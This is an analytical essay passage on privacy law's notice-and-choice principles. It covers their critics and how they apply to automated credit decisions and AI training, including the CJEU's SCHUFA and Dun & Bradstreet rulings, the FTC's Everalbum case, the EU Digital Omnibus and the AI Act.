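Reading online privacy policies would take a user 40 minutes a day, the ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* reported. To estimate the cost, McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at a quarter of the average wage and an hour at work at twice the average wage. The total for all American internet users was about $781 billion a year, not including time spent comparing policies.

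The result depends heavily on the number of sites, and their lower bound of 119 sites a year gives about 20 hours. Nobody spends 244 hours a year reading privacy policies. Cranor, who studies them for a living, said in Tkacik (2017), *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that she does not. The estimate is best taken as a test of whether the model could work as intended, and even 20 hours a year is far more than most people would spend reading policies.

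Later research often repeats the old estimates. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), for example, takes its figure of at least 181 hours a year from earlier work. New measurements of the policies suggest that the problem has grown. *A BERT-based Empirical Study of Privacy Policies' Compliance with GDPR* (2024) found that the policies of 5G mobile operators averaged about 4,085 words, or 16 minutes at the same reading speed, and required roughly 14 years of education to understand. Mobile operators may be wordier than most companies, but *Entailment-Driven Privacy Policy Classification with LLMs* (2024) cites a finding that policies grew by around 25% worldwide after the GDPR, a law meant to make them clearer. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), recent studies still find privacy policies vague and hard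 to read.

This evidence counts strongly against treating an unread notice as the basis of consent, but less against publishing notices, because regulators, journalists and rival companies can read them on everyone else's behalf. The 1973 committee wanted annual notices partly to allow this kind of public scrutiny. Cate finds it tortured that the FTC enforces promises no customer relied on, but the agency would have had far fewer cases without them.

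### Consequences nobody can foresee

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people cannot judge the risk of a disclosure when they make it, a problem that shorter notices would not solve. The harm often comes later, when someone combines the information with other data. A woman might see no danger in letting one company know which library books she borrows and another know which vitamins she buys. A third company that obtains both records may infer that she is pregnant. Neither of the first two companies could have warned her in its notice, because neither knew what the third would hold.

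This seems to me the most damaging of the criticisms, because it applies even to a patient reader with a perfectly honest notice.

The criticism has less force where the use of data is simple and immediate, as when a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. Solove also saw the dilemma his title refers to, which is that if the law overrides consent whenever people might misjudge the consequences, it takes away choices that some of them would make deliberately.

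### The design of the choice

Companies also design the screens on which people give consent. In 2000, the FTC found that some sites promised to share data only with the user's consent, then obtained that consent through a pre-ticked box at the end of a form.

Midas Nouwens and colleagues measured the effect of such designs in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020). In a field experiment with 40 participants, they varied the cookie notices that people saw while browsing. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised the consent rate by 22–23 percentage points, while putting more detailed options on that page lowered it by 8–20 points. Whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page made no difference.

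Forty people is a small sample, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But if moving one button changes the answer of about one person in five, a click is poor evidence of what people want. A regulator can fix this fairly simply by requiring a refuse button that is as easy to find as the accept button. The same researchers found that only 11.8% of 680 banners on popular British websites met minimum requirements they had drawn from European law. Much of the trouble with cookie banners therefore comes from weak enforcement, but better enforcement would not answer Solove's objection.

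### Who carries the burden

Cate mainly objects that notice and choice replaced duties on companies with decisions for individuals. Under the OECD Guidelines, a company must collect data fairly and keep them accurate whatever its customers have agreed to. Under the FTC's model, a company can put almost anything in a notice, and customers who dislike the terms must protect themselves. Choice can also be useless or harmful. The average American credit report changed four times a day when Cate wrote, and few people would want to approve each update. If they could approve only the favorable ones, lenders could no longer rely on the reports.

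Gellman and Marc Rotenberg, a former president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reply that the FTC's list is a shortened version of the principles. If so, its failure does not discredit the full set. Cate partly agrees, since he wants lawmakers to "reclaim the original broader concept". He is less persuasive when he extends the complaint to Europe, where consent does not release a controller from its other duties.

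In *The Inadequate, Invaluable Fair Information Practices* (2017), law professor Woodrow Hartzog values the principles as a common foundation for privacy law around the world but thinks they are not enough on their own. The evidence on cookie banners supports him, because none of the eight OECD principles directly addresses screen design.

Jim Harper, a libertarian writer on privacy, objects that the principles blur the difference between government and private record keeping. The two do differ, because a tax office can compel people to hand over information, while a shop's customers can go elsewhere. But people do not choose the credit bureau that keeps a file on them, and McDonald and Cranor point out that some popular websites, such as Wikipedia, have no direct substitute. Harper's distinction is a good reason to limit government more strictly, but a weaker reason to leave companies to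 the market.

### Replacements for individual consent

Cate would keep notice and choice for some purposes and add rules against specific harms. Other consumer protection law already works this way, setting basic standards that buyers do not negotiate. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act contains a few such rules, including a ban on sharing account numbers with outside companies for marketing. These rules protect people who don't read privacy notices, but lawmakers must decide in advance what counts as harm, which is difficult if the danger comes from combining data in ways nobody has tried yet. Sears said it wanted its customers' data for market research, so a rule against harmful uses might have let it collect their bank statements.

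Hartzog and Neil Richards have proposed a duty of loyalty, which would govern the relationship between a company and the people who trust it with their data, instead of particular uses of the data. The company could not use the data, or design its products, against those people's interests. Sears would have had trouble defending its software under such a duty, however clear the notice. But the duty is vague, because courts would have to decide what customers' interests are, and a company that earns its money from targeted advertising has a standing incentive to interpret them in its own favor.

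Proposed collective consent assemblies would keep consent but move the decision from individuals to a group. A small group could spend days studying a practice, far longer than any customer would, and could consider its effects on people who never signed up. Assemblies would still face Solove's problem that data may be combined in unforeseen ways, though they could attach conditions and revisit a decision. Their decisions would also bind people who disagreed, so an assembly would need a convincing claim to represent everyone whose data were at stake.

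## The principles applied to automated decisions and AI

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person with little or no human judgement. Credit scoring is one of the oldest examples, and a refused loan shows fairly precisely how far the 1973 principles apply.

### A refused loan under the 1973 code

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a private German credit information agency, sent it negative information about her. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how much each counted.

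If the 1973 code had applied to SCHUFA, the ban on secret systems would have ensured that OQ could learn that the agency kept files and what kinds of data they held. Her control over new uses of her data would have mattered if SCHUFA had passed her score to an employer, but not when it gave the score to a lender, because the agency keeps its files to supply lenders. The right to correct a record would have helped her most. If SCHUFA had listed a debt she never owed, it would have had to amend the entry, and a recalculated score might have got her the loan.

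The correction would not have changed the scoring model. Such a model is typically a set of weights that an agency estimates from the past records of many borrowers. Even when the agency next estimates the weights, one amended record among millions would hardly change them. If the model lowers scores too much for a change of address, an applicant cannot fix that by correcting her own file.

Access has a similar limit, because OQ could have read every entry in her file without learning why they produced a poor score. As the CJEU described it, SCHUFA's method predicts her behaviour from that of similar people, which the 1973 committee had called statistical stereotyping.

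Accurate data do not solve the problem. Suppose a model gives each of 100 applicants a 20% chance of default, and the estimate is exactly right for the group. Twenty will default and 80 will repay. A lender that refuses all 100 turns away 80 people who would have repaid, even if every entry in their files is true. The fifth principle, that data must be reliable for their intended use, comes closest to covering this case. A court could read it as a duty to test the model, but this model would pass because its estimate is right for the group.

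### From French law to Article 22

France's data protection law of January 1978 regulated how automated profiles could be used in decisions. It barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on automated processing that profiled their personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The law also let people learn and contest their data and, unlike the American code, the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

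The EU's 1995 Directive adopted a version of the French rule, and Article 22 of the GDPR later replaced that version. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

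A lender can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends, because the decision is then arguably not "solely" automated. Article 22 also omits the right to an explanation of the decision that the GDPR's preamble mentions. The binding duty is in the articles on notice and access, which require "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### SCHUFA and the question of who decides

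SCHUFA had told OQ that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law if the lender alone was treated as making the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

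On 7 December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score is an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle, when clients such as banks give it a determining role in granting credit (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, press release, 2023). The Wiesbaden court had found that they did. The CJEU left it to that court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception and, if so, whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other conditions.

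As the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the Article 22 duties therefore fall on the credit agency and not just on the lender. SCHUFA would owe someone like OQ meaningful information about its logic, and could no longer refer her to a lender that didn't have that information. This is sensible, because the duty falls on the company that knows how the score works. The weakness is the requirement that the score play a "determining role" in the lender's decision. A lender that combines the score with its own checks may take the score outside Article 22, and the applicant cannot see how the lender weighed them.

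The CJEU decided a companion case the same day on older principles, which did not require an explanation of the scoring model. When a court releases someone from their remaining debts, Germany's public insolvency register keeps a record of it for six months, but credit agencies kept that record for three years under an industry code of conduct. The CJEU held that the agencies could not keep it longer than the register did, and that people could have it deleted.

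### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a phone company refused a customer a mobile contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had found the customer's finances inadequate. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer enough information about the logic involved. The Vienna city authority was responsible for enforcing that decision but declined to act because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had already disclosed enough. A second court then asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose, and what should happen if that information contained trade secrets.

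The CJEU answered in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so an algorithm or a list of every computational step would not be sufficient. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule.

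A useful answer to a refused borrower might be that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can then check whether the agency has the right address history, and she knows what would need to change. She still does not know whether it is fair to count length of residence. The ruling makes it easier for her to contest an inference, but she must still show what is wrong with it.

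Spain's data protection agency suggests disclosures that would help with this. The OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024) reports that they include the weight of each piece of data in the decision, the system's error rates, any audits, and whether a qualified person supervises the system. Error rates let an applicant see how often the system is wrong about other people, which she can't learn from her own file.

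### American answers

In the United States, federal credit law entitles rejected applicants to the lender's specific reasons. California has added broader rules on automated decision-making technology, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using it, let them opt out, and explain on request how the system reached its result in their case.

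The right to opt out is limited. A business generally does not have to offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules also apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. California's privacy act also exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws already cover. The new rules may therefore protect an applicant for an ordinary bank loan less than an applicant for a job or a flat.

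The FTC has dealt more directly with trained models. Everalbum, a California company, ran an app for storing photographs. According to the FTC's complaint, the company told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for most of them it was on by default and they could not turn it off. The company also promised to delete the photographs of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Everalbum used faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete former users' photographs, the numerical representations of faces it had made without users' express consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

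Deleting the model takes away the benefit of the misconduct, which deleting the photographs alone would not have done. But the case rested on broken promises, like much of the FTC's earlier privacy work. The FTC would have found it much harder to act against a company that had described its plans accurately. Deleting a general-purpose model with millions of users would also be far more drastic than deleting one company's face recognition software.

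The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) proposed a wider set of protections. It kept limits on data collection and use in its section on data privacy, and elsewhere called for notice, explanations and access to a human alternative. It also called for safe and effective systems and protection against algorithmic discrimination, neither of which is among the five principles of 1973. The Blueprint had no legal force. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on it, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

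### Training data, purpose and consent

Credit agencies know what their scores are for, but developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, collect huge amounts of text and images before anyone knows all the ways the models will be used. This makes purpose limitation difficult to apply, because "training an AI model" gives little indication of what will happen to the people in the data. In 2023, an international assembly of privacy regulators pointed out that purpose limitation is hard to reconcile with such indiscriminate collection.

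The French regulator, CNIL, has tried to adapt the rule. According to the OECD, CNIL generally treats development and use as serving one purpose if the developer already knows how the system will operate. If the uses are not yet settled, as with a general-purpose model, the developer must describe the purpose of development with sufficient precision. This requirement still constrains developers somewhat, but even a precise description of a model's capabilities cannot list everything its users will do with it.

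Consent is also hard to apply when future uses are unknown. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the example of a voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobook narration. A model trained on those recordings could imitate the actor making a political endorsement or giving financial advice. Much training data also comes from scraping, the automated copying of web pages, and developers usually don't ask the people described on those pages for consent. The 1973 rule on new uses would require a developer to get consent from each of them.

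Withdrawing consent is also difficult because the influence of a person's data is spread through a trained model's parameters. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that removing it is technically hard and may be impossible at large scale. Retraining without the data is expensive and slow. Correction is difficult for the same reason. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for a real person, there may be no stored entry for the developer to amend. The OECD asks, without answering, whether the developer should then have to delete the whole model.

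In practice, European developers often rely on legitimate interest, although it has been a matter of dispute whether large-scale training passes the balancing test.

### The Council's position on AI training

The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR to address this question. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on the package. A new Article 88bis would expressly allow controllers to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Sensitive data, such as health data, could be present only incidentally. A controller that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

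White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's Irish presidency said the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calls the change "digital expropriation". Noyb's *AI* (2026) objects that the article would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and data they entered in chats or on social media decades ago. The group also reads the text as meaning that the company's interest automatically outweighs theirs.

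Cornelißen disagrees on this last point, because the article refers to the existing lawful basis and the balancing test is part of that basis. Cornelißen's reading seems more natural. But a developer would argue that the legislature had already recognised its interest, and noyb has reason to fear that regulators would find it harder to object.

The Council added a reference to the right to object, which noyb dismisses because the GDPR already contains that right. That is true for processing based on legitimate interest, but the Council's text would also extend the right to AI processing on other lawful bases. The right would do little for someone who does not know that a developer has scraped their old posts.

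*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that the governments of Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia complained that a special rule for AI would break with the GDPR's practice of treating all technologies alike. According to noyb, Germany supported the position, but *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Germany had pressed for more deregulation, so its vote was not a defence of stricter privacy rules.

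None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. In October, Parliament's two lead negotiators were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Stroebele Romero quotes one negotiator, the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand, as ruling out compromises on data protection, while the other, the conservative Aura Salla, wants a "real deregulation agenda".

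The Council also wants to make it easier for controllers to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests from data subjects, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) notes. For people subject to automated decisions, this may matter as much as the training rule. OQ's case began with an access request, and Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. Turki (2026) reported in November, in *Digitaler Omnibus*, that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the Commission's original proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

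### Harm without a personal record

The OECD adopted separate principles for AI in 2019 and updated them in 2024. In its 2024 paper, it compared them with its privacy principles to see where AI and privacy policymakers could work together. The table summarizes the comparison.

| OECD AI principle | Where privacy rules help | What lies mostly outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Weighing social benefits against intrusions on privacy | Effects on jobs and the environment |
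| Human rights, fairness and privacy | Lawful basis, purpose limitation, accurate data, some protection against discrimination | Manipulation of public opinion at scale |
| Transparency and explainability | Telling people about the use of their data and the logic of decisions | Explanations that help developers improve a model |
| Robustness, security and safety | Protecting personal data | Detecting safety faults in a model |
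| Accountability | Risk assessments and records of data processing | Records of how developers designed and tested the whole system |

Privacy principles and AI principles overlap a great deal, but the same word can mean different things in each. Privacy regulators mainly use "fairness" to mean handling data as people would reasonably expect, without deceiving them. AI researchers more often mean that a system's results should not be systematically worse for one group. A lender could be completely open about using postcodes and still disadvantage an ethnic minority concentrated in certain districts. The OECD notes that privacy regulators do consider discrimination, but usually approach it through the processing of someone's personal data.

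The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how they are used. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts the heaviest continuing duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. The provider of a credit-scoring system must manage its risks, examine its training data for bias, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider must do this before any applicant complains, which can expose flaws in the model that no borrower could detect from her own file.

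Software that acts as a safety component in the supply of electricity is also high-risk under the Act, whether or not it processes personal data. The 1973 committee left computers that ran power systems out of its report because they did not involve personal records. A right to inspect one's file would not protect anyone from a grid failure. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as serious threats to public safety.

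Risk-based rules also have gaps, because legislators must decide in advance which uses are dangerous, whereas the GDPR applies to personal data even in uses nobody foresaw. The AI Act also gives individuals fewer rights than the GDPR does. It entitles people to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but otherwise relies mainly on providers' own assessments and on regulators. In June 2026 Parliament approved changes to simplify compliance while keeping the risk-based approach, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The changes took effect in July and postponed some of the Act's deadlines.
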